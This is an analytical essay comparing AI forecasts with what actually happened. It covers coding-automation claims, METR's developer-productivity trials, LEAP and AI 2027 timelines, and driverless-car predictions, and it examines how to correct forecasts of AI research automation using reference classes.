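In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

| Reading | Evidence | Wait ratio |
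|---|---|---|
| 90% of code at Anthropic, on Amodei's word | He called it true there in October 2025 | About 1.2 |
| 90% of code at Anthropic, on a published figure | Over 90% in September 2026 | At most 3 |
| 90% of all code | Not close in early 2026 | At least 1.8 |
| Essentially all code at Anthropic | "Over 90%" does not settle it | Unknown |

The first three ratios compare the actual wait with the full six months he allowed. The evidence for the third row is thin. METR (2026) cited an estimate in February that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had written about 4% of the changes submitted to GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Other AI tools also contribute, and people submit AI-written code under their own names, so AI's total share was higher, but very unlikely to have reached 90%.

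Amodei's forecast was right or up to a year early for his own company, which fits what Todd found for company leaders in general. The forecast was also narrower than many listeners assumed. He said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make design decisions, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence of how much faster they worked.

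### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Forecasts of working speed did much worse. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.

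| Group | Expected effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured** | **19% more** |

The ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it was about 1.6 times what the developers had forecast and 1.9 times what the experts had forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown would have been far from any of the forecasts. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.

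The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool, before. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, AI sped up programmers by 56%, but they were building a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests. Experts who relied on results of that kind would have expected a large benefit. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They also warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

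The first trial's result probably did not hold for long. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it estimated that AI now cut the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The developers' original forecast of a 24% cut falls within the returning group's interval, so their forecast may have been less than a year early.

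METR considers even these figures unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and the real time saving was likely larger.

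The remaining evidence is people's own estimates, which the first trial had shown to be poor. Anthropic surveyed its staff about how much AI sped up their coding. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's use of the answers and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

### LEAP's forecasts of task length and general AI

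Respondents to LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

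AI had passed the public's forecast more than seven months early and had nearly reached the other two forecasts. At a doubling every four months, it would have passed both before the end of May. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

The experts' median matches an older trend. METR had measured time horizons doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, a seven-month doubling gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, which was the experts' median, and a four-month doubling gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. The experts' starting point was also out of date, as in the AI Digest survey, because Anthropic had announced Mythos two weeks before the LEAP survey opened but METR had not yet published a measurement of it.

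Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters put the 50% date at 2028 and the public put it at 2037. If the four-month doubling continues from the May result, or if Todd's forecast for December is right, AI will reach eight hours by about February 2027. The experts' wait ratio would then be about 0.2.

The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because nobody could run that test, the question resolves when more than half of LEAP's own panellists agree that such a system exists.

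The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote only the 2050 date, which leaves out the 20% chance that there is no such agreement this century. With that chance included, the date by which experts think it more likely than not is about 2057. Superforecasters, also assuming that it happens, gave 2047, slightly earlier than the experts, although in the 2022 tournament they had forecast slower progress than the experts on every AI benchmark.

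Nobody can score these forecasts for years, and they don't follow directly from expected progress on task length. Someone can expect AI to complete month-long programming tasks by 2028 and still doubt that it will soon match most professionals at everything else. Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 benchmarks as those who expected it later. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore did not show which group to trust about general AI.

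### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions about many of these measures. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and then research, reaching superintelligence within the year. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has graded it twice by estimating the pace of events relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that something predicted to take one year took two, which is a wait ratio of 2.

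AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted, a wait ratio of 1.5. Some predictions were too fast and others too slow.

| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
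| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Well behind schedule |

The time-horizon result depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed, but that graph contained an error. In the scenario, the SWE-bench score rose 13 points from 72%, but the actual score rose 2.5 points.

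By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, a wait ratio of between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of the improvement may come from dropping older items from the list, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The project was also grading its own work, but its conclusion that the scenario ran somewhat fast is unflattering, and the published numbers support it.

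Research speed-up lagged furthest among the technical measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. METR's November report on Anthropic complicates that verdict. If AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.8 times its former level, the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of the year was nearly right. However, *AI 2027* forecast the speed of software research, while METR estimated the speed at which capabilities improve, which also depends on computing power. If software research and growth in computing power had each supplied half of the earlier progress, software research would have to go 2.6 times as fast to raise the total to 1.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers events several months ahead of the scenario.

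Uncertainty about the present speed also makes forecasts of automation uncertain. The project defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. One of its models assumes that the excess of AI-assisted coding speed over normal speed keeps doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the present speed at 2 times normal, the doubling time at five months and the speed needed at 20 times normal. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

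| Present coding speed | Source of the estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times normal | METR's second trial, newly recruited developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's judgment | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

The dates are all counted from August 2026 and differ only in the assumed present speed. Forecasters who agree about everything else could still differ by two and a half years, because they have no accepted measurement of how much AI helps today. In the spring, Kokotajlo had already moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

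### Whether the proxies and the practice differ

Forecasters underestimated the length of tasks AI could complete, which is measured numerically, and overestimated how much time AI would save a working developer. The difference between tidy tasks and real work would explain this apparent pattern. Forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning engineering, but Epoch AI warns that a high score does not show that AI can automate research. Each of the benchmark's seven tasks gives clear feedback and requires the AI to do few things at once, while researchers at a company work with millions of lines of code and run many experiments in parallel.

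The evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks, because different people forecast task lengths and automation. LEAP's panel, which has generally expected slow progress, forecast the task lengths. The best-known automation forecasts came from Amodei and *AI 2027*, both of which expected fast progress. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the target or the forecaster caused the difference. *AI 2027* itself forecast too high a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark, and too little revenue, a practical result.

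On practical use, most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. They underestimated how much workers would use AI, while in METR's trial people overestimated how much time it would save. These errors are compatible, since the developers in the trial kept using AI while it slowed them down.

### Driverless cars

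Driverless cars give a longer record of forecasts for a practical ability, and most of those from companies were much too early.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His son should not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Public service without drivers in part of the Phoenix area, October 2020 | 1.2 |
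| December 2015 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars in early 2026 | At least 5 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels for ride services in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | At least 1.8 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in February 2022 | 2.0 |

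Urmson's ratio is generous because it counts a service in one part of Arizona, while teenagers elsewhere still had to learn to drive. He presented the date as his team's goal. If that goal was a car that can replace a licence wherever people live, the ratio was at least 2.4 by early 2026. Musk also said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020.

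These companies already had cars that drove well most of the time. Google reported to California's regulators that its test drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015. By 2019, when the project was called Waymo, the figure was about once every 13,000 miles. A tenfold improvement in four years would look like rapid success on a benchmark, but a car can go thousands of miles without help and still be far from safe enough. American drivers have a crash that police record only about once every 500,000 miles, though this figure is not directly comparable because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash.

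Proving that a car is safe enough takes even longer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless fleet must travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, ten years after Urmson's talk.

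Time horizons allow a far higher failure rate than driverless cars can. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task at which it fails one time in five, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving, using how long a car drives before it needs help. A company cannot tell from that trend when it can remove the driver.

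Cruise's record shows how much one rare event can matter. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Few engineers would have thought to test for that sequence. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024. Cruise took twice as long as it had forecast to offer its first public rides, and it never met the forecast if that required a lasting service.

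Waymo expanded slowly at first and then quickly. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year. The service fulfils a forecast of "driverless taxis in several large cities" but not one of "a car that drives itself anywhere", because the cars operate only in areas the company has chosen and mapped.

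Researchers made a longer forecast for truck driving. In the 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, their median date for AI outperforming human drivers was 2027. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

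## What the records share and whether a correction carries over

People have expected too much of AI about as often as too little. The table covers the main records from 1958 to 2026. For forecasts of a date, the error is the wait ratio, and "or more" means the wait has not ended.

| Made | Forecasters | Target | Kind of target | Progress against forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | World chess champion | Scored | Slower | Ratio 3.9 |
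| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines tackling the hardest science | Open-ended | Slower | Ratio 4.0 or more |
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Human-level AI | Open-ended | Slower | Ratio 1.3 or more |
| 1986 | Levy, from program ratings | World chess champion | Scored | Slower | Ratio 1.4 |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey | World chess champion | Scored | Faster | Ratio 0.7 |
| 1990 and 2000 | Game programmers | Level of play in 15 games | Scored | Slower | All four clear misses |
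| 1994 | Levy | World-champion level at Go | Scored | Faster | Ratio 0.5 |
| 2015–17 | Car and technology companies | Driverless cars | Practical | Slower | Ratios from 1.2 to 5 or more |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Angry Birds | Scored | Slower | Ratio 2.6 or more |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Simple Python code | Judged by hand | Faster | Ratio 0.5 |
| From 2019 | Metaculus crowd | AI benchmarks | Scored | Faster | Above the median on average |
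| From 2019 | Metaculus crowd | Papers and supercomputers | Other number | Slower | Below the median on average |
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | 50% on MATH | Scored | Faster | Ratio 0.2 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold | Scored | Faster | Ratio 0.2 |
| 2022 | Domain experts | Olympiad gold | Scored | Faster | Ratio 0.4 |
| 2022 | Both groups | Carbon captured from the air | Other number | Slower | Forecasts 32 and 60 times too high |
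| 2023 | AI researchers | A Millennium Prize problem | Scored, no partial marks | Faster | Ratio 0.1 |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | Five benchmarks | Scored | Mixed | 81% of the 80% ranges held |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | AI companies' revenue | Practical | Faster | $30 billion against $16 billion |
| 2025 | Amodei | 90% of code at Anthropic | Practical | Slower | Ratio between 1.2 and 3 |
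| 2025 | Open-source developers | Time saved by AI tools | Practical | Slower | Tasks took 1.6 times as long as forecast |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Overall pace of events | Mixed | Slower | Ratio 1.1 to 1.4 by August 2026 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | 75% on FrontierMath | Scored | Faster | Ratio 0.2 or less |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | Task length at the end of 2026 | Scored | Faster | Nearly reached within weeks |
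| 2026 | AI Futures Project | Speed-up of AI research | Open-ended | Faster | Above the 96th percentile |

The 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser reproduces, asked British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years, which puts the median near 2014. The ratio of 1.3 assumes that today's systems don't qualify, and some people would dispute that.

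Progress was slower than forecast in twelve rows, faster in twelve and mixed in one. This tie is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because a slightly different list would break it. The dates are more informative. Among the scored targets that people forecast before 2017, progress was slower than expected in four rows and faster in two. Among those they forecast from 2019 onwards, it was faster in seven and mixed in one. If a clear score made people too cautious, progress should have been faster than expected in most of the older rows too, since chess had as clear a score in 1958 as FrontierMath had in 2025.

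### Six explanations for a shared bias

A laboratory that can score a task automatically can also train on it, by having a model attempt the task many times and rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three. Those three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately worked on and a computer can check. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not concentrated on training for. Progress on WeirdML had not sped up, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

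This explanation fits FrontierMath but not Angry Birds. The game has a built-in score and people held competitions for programs, yet the programs kept losing to humans long after researchers expected them to win. A score probably speeds up progress only if a company with money wants to raise it. In that case, the money matters more than the score, and companies also spend money on things that have no score.

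In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that people extend the present in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". Todd made this mistake with FrontierMath and has said so. Shannon's explanation doesn't fit the Edmonton survey, because chess ratings rose in a roughly straight line that would have been easy to extend, and the median expert still named too late a date. Shannon was also writing about technology in general, and the best-known AI forecasts of the 1960s were too optimistic.

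People who build benchmarks may also be picking tasks that AI will soon be able to do. A test can't separate good systems from bad ones if they all score zero or have all mastered it, so the builders choose tasks just beyond what the best systems can do. AI is closer to solving such tasks than their difficulty for humans suggests. MATH, where the best model started at about 7%, fits this account, but the Millennium problems don't, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them for their importance to mathematicians.

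Shannon's second explanation was that people who forecast from past trends can't foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. Forecasters who assume that the current method will continue tend to underestimate progress, because developers switch to a new method when it works better and ignore it when it works worse. Go fits this explanation well, since programs changed method twice in the decade before AlphaGo. Chess is again the counterexample, because Deep Blue won by searching deeper on faster chips, the same approach its predecessors had used, and most of the named experts still predicted too late a date. Prieto reviewed the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament and saw no obvious common cause. None looked like the result of a paper that came out just before the deadline.

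Part of the trouble may be that some forecasters don't know AI well and assume that little will change, but people who know the field have underestimated it too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. He reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. It did, so their Brier score on the question is 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters' forecast for Olympiad gold was also lower than the domain experts', which is consistent with unfamiliarity being a cause. But the AI researchers who answered the December 2024 survey put a Millennium problem at about 2054. According to Alexander, specialist AI forecasting programs have also underestimated AI, although they now match the best humans on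 ordinary questions.

The sixth explanation is that people score the record too early, when only the early milestones have been reached. This fits Alexander's 2023 count of nine early successes and no late ones, which he made before any of the relevant dates had passed. It can't explain the Hypermind forecasts for MATH. Those forecasts were for the score on a fixed date, so a disappointing score would have counted just as the surprising one did.

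None of the six covers every case. Money together with a new method comes closest, because it accounts for Go, MATH, Olympiad gold and AI's results on the Millennium problems, and the lack of money helps to explain Angry Birds. Driverless cars are the main exception. Google, Ford, General Motors and Tesla all funded them, and the neural networks that recognise pedestrians improved a great deal in those years. But failures had serious consequences, and all four companies' forecasts were too early.

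### One advance, many results

Language models reached eight targets sooner than at least one panel of forecasters expected: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad gold, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's task lengths and a Millennium problem. A single advance in language models can improve several of these results at once, so they are weaker evidence that forecasters are too cautious than eight independent results would be.

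In 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest best fitted the results on a general index of capabilities, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast. In the same few months, companies also gave models more computing power per question and used more reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI can't say which change mattered most. A forecaster who didn't foresee this improvement would have been wrong about the Olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and task lengths together. The jump in the MATH score came earlier, in 2022, before reasoning models.

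Suppose that *n* forecast errors all have the same spread, and that any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Eight cases with a correlation of 0.6 count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 8 / 5.2, or about 1.5 independent cases. If the correlation is 0.3, they count as 2.6, and if it is 0.9, they count as 1.1. More benchmarks would hardly help, because the count can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.6.

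The same correlation makes the eight results less surprising. If forecasters have no bias and their errors are independent, the chance that progress beats the median forecast on all eight is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 15%.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between forecast errors, so 0.6 is a guess. The nearest evidence is about benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports that a single general dimension dominates scores on 39 benchmarks. These figures probably overstate the correlation between forecast errors, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything,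 which makes scores rise together even when forecasters expected the improvement.

The forecasters overlap as well. Eli Lifland took part in the 2021 contest on MATH, helped run the AI Digest survey and now forecasts research automation for the AI Futures Project. The superforecasters' errors on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad all come from one tournament, in which participants debated their answers.

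People who argue for later dates have the same problem, because all four driverless-car companies faced the same rare hazards and the same need to prove safety. If the errors in their forecasts also have a correlation of 0.6, the four forecasts count as 1.4 independent cases, so each side is generalising from little more than one event.

### Sceptics on games, optimists on practical uses

A popular compromise is that sceptics are wrong about games and tests, while optimists are wrong about useful applications. Its supporters cite chess, Go and the Olympiad for the first claim, and driverless cars and factory robots for the second. Automating AI research would be useful, so on this view a forecaster should expect it later than the optimists do.

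Games give the compromise less support than people assume. Optimists were wrong about chess in 1958, and about Othello, bridge and Angry Birds. Revenue is a better test, because customers pay for AI they find useful or enjoyable, and optimists' revenue forecasts were too low. The AI Digest respondents, most of whom expected fast progress, forecast about half the revenue that AI companies reached by the end of 2025. Even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue for its leading company.

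Supporters of the compromise can answer that revenue measures what people buy, not how much work AI does for them. Video games, for example, earn a lot of money without automating any jobs. The objection is fair, but it leaves few forecasts to judge the compromise by. The developers in METR's study did expect more help from AI than they got. Across the economy as a whole, Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now.

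Among the practical cases, the direction of the forecast error depends somewhat more on whether the task is physical than on whether it is useful. Progress was slower than forecast on cars, folding laundry and capturing carbon, all of which need machines that handle solid objects or large amounts of air. It was faster than forecast on revenue and on the share of work tasks that use AI, which depend mostly on software. METR's trial is an exception, because the developers worked entirely on computers and the results still fell short of forecasts. AI researchers also do most of their work on computers, but their experiments need chips, power and time.

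### Arguments that the correction carries over

Much of AI research consists of small tasks with a checkable result, such as whether a program runs faster or a new training method lowers the error rate. Companies can train models on these tasks as they did on mathematics. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates coding first and the rest of research soon afterwards. If forecasters were too cautious about mathematics because they underrated this kind of training, they may be too cautious about AI research for the same reason.

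The evidence from Anthropic only partly supports the argument. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody has shown a similar speed-up in choosing which questions to study. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own results, since harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

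Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by far more than two. A model's capability depends on how much computing power a company trains it with and on how efficient the training methods are. Researchers improve only the methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes about four times the labour and tripling it takes about nine. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra suggests a multiple of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of twelve.

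The squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If better methods accounted for half of the earlier progress and AI caused all of the speed-up, those two figures correspond to 1.4 and 23 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff reports don't narrow this range much, because METR's trial showed how unreliable self-estimates like these can be.

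Another argument is that the gap between AI's performance on tests with known answers and on unsolved mathematical problems was smaller than forecasters such as Todd had expected. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Forecasters who rely on a gap between tests and original work have therefore already been badly wrong once. The counterargument is that a computer can check a proof, however original, but cannot check whether a research direction is promising.

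The most direct evidence concerns research itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's report as showing that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4%. By their definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic member of the group, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. By November, all of them expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

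This is a forecast of an open-ended capability, and it seems to have erred in the same direction as the forecasts for mathematics. But the outcome is METR's estimate, and its range includes speed-ups much smaller than 1.7. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project had graded the speed of software research as far behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but in November it put AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead. The two measures are not identical, but an assessment that reverses within a year, largely because of one report, is a poor basis for a wait ratio. Using simple extrapolations, the same group dated the superhuman researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, depending on which trend it extended.

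### Arguments that it does not

A wait ratio can't be calculated without an arrival date, and people may never agree on one for automated research. METR had more access to Anthropic than any other outside group that has published an assessment, yet it found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The lack of a score does not delay the event, but it does mean that nobody can check whether a correction improved the forecast.

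The need for experiments may also slow research. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in a day, while a large training run takes weeks and a company can afford only a few. Cotra's calculation also counts chips for experiments as half of what discovery requires. However, Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

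Choosing goals is a harder problem. Somebody has to decide which result would be worth having, and training by reward works poorly when a company may learn only years later whether the choice was good. AI might compensate by trying so many directions that it needs less judgment about each, as chess programs made up for poor judgment with deeper search. This argument assumes that experiments are cheap, so it is weakest for the largest and most expensive ones.

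Researchers have generalised from games before, with poor results. Muehlhauser cites a history of AI in which young scientists in the field in the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess would mean reaching the core of human thought. By another account, John McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. This precedent counts less against generalising today, because the models that won Olympiad gold also write code and answer questions, and because the current argument is about forecasters' errors, not about whether mathematics contains the whole of intelligence.

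If errors do carry over, the same person should err in the same direction on both kinds of target. Simon and Newell's forecasts are a small test, and the three discussed here all underestimated the wait. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* lists their forecasts about chess and an important new theorem, along with one that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast has a wait ratio of 3.9. The theorem forecast has a ratio of 3.8 if the Robbins conjecture counts, a 1930s algebra problem that a computer program proved in 1996, and 6.8 if only a Millennium problem is important enough. Psychologists still don't write most of their theories as programs, so the ratio for that forecast is at least 6.8.

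Later forecasters were less consistent in the direction of their errors. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave too early a date for AI to master Angry Birds and too late a date for it to write Python, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated revenue. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. This matters because the researchers' four-year forecast for Angry Birds covered a much shorter period than most people's forecasts for research automation.

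Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that a good record on capabilities doesn't extend to politics, the economy or culture. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would turn into agents that write notes to themselves, and nearly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was wrong that AI would cause a great surge of propaganda and split the internet into ideological camps. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. It had China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo's point applies to research automation because when it happens depends partly on choices by governments and companies. Lifland and colleagues leave one such choice, a deliberate slowdown, out of their forecast.

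### A worked correction

Steven Edwards tried a version of this correction in the Usenet discussion by Phelps and Whitley. In 1985 he bet $50 that a chess program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990, and a program called Hitech did so about a year early. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world-champion level by the end of 1995, but Deep Blue's victory didn't come until 1997. The early arrival of a 2400-rated program was a poor guide to when a program would reach world-champion level, even though the game and the measure were the same.

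Suppose a forecaster expects the automation of AI research in ten years and wants to correct for past errors. Three earlier forecasts with clear scores give different corrections. In 2022, domain experts predicted that Olympiad gold would take 7.9 years, and it took about 2.9, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 0.37. The ratio was 0.73 for the median answer in Edmonton and 1.4 for Levy's extension of chess ratings. Multiplying the ten years by each ratio gives 3.7, 7.3 or 14 years. The geometric mean of the three ratios is 0.72, which gives a combined answer of 7.2 years.

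That figure is less precise than it looks. Even if the three errors are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average ratio runs from 0.14 to 3.8. The corrected wait could therefore be from 1.4 to 38 years, so three cases are too few to show whether the forecaster should make the date earlier or later.

Other classes are just as easy to defend, and they give very different results.

| Reference class | Reason for choosing it | Average ratio | Ten years becomes |
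|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics forecasts since 2021 | Same technology as today's AI researchers | 0.2 | 2 years |
| Olympiad, Edmonton and Levy's ratings | Clear scores, from two periods | 0.72 | 7.2 years |
| Chess and Go champions | Computers overtaking the best humans | 1.2 | 12 years |
| Driverless cars | A practical job with rare, costly failures | At least 2.2 | At least 22 years |
| Good in 1962 and the 1972 survey | Machines doing science or general thinking | At least 2.3 | At least 23 years |

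The averages are geometric means, and the mathematics row combines MATH, the two Olympiad forecasts, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems. The corrected waits differ by a factor of more than ten, although each correction starts from the same forecast of ten years. The class closest to research automation in subject gives the longest wait, and the class closest to it in technology gives the shortest.

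The ratios also depend on who made the forecast. Events have generally taken one to three times as long as AI company leaders predicted, while AI researchers predicted that a Millennium problem would take about ten times as long as it did. If the ten-year forecast comes from a company leader, researchers' forecasts are the wrong reference class, whatever the target.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the errors carry over can apply part of the correction, as Kahneman and Tversky advised for book sales. Suppose that errors in the chosen class have a correlation of 0.3 with errors about research automation, and that both vary by about the same amount. The forecaster would then raise the ratio to the power of 0.3. A ten-year forecast becomes 6.2 years using the mathematics class and about 13 using the driverless-car class. These differ by a factor of two, compared with eleven with the full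 correction. Nobody has measured this correlation, and if it is zero, the forecast should stay at ten years.

Another problem is that some forecasters have already corrected themselves. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's even odds before 2029 implied a wait of about 2.4 years. Applying the mathematics ratio of 0.2 would have moved the date to early 2027. The group has since moved its forecast to 2027 anyway, mainly because of METR's report. Applying the ratio again, to a November forecast of mid-2027, would put superhuman AI researchers in the last week of December 2026.
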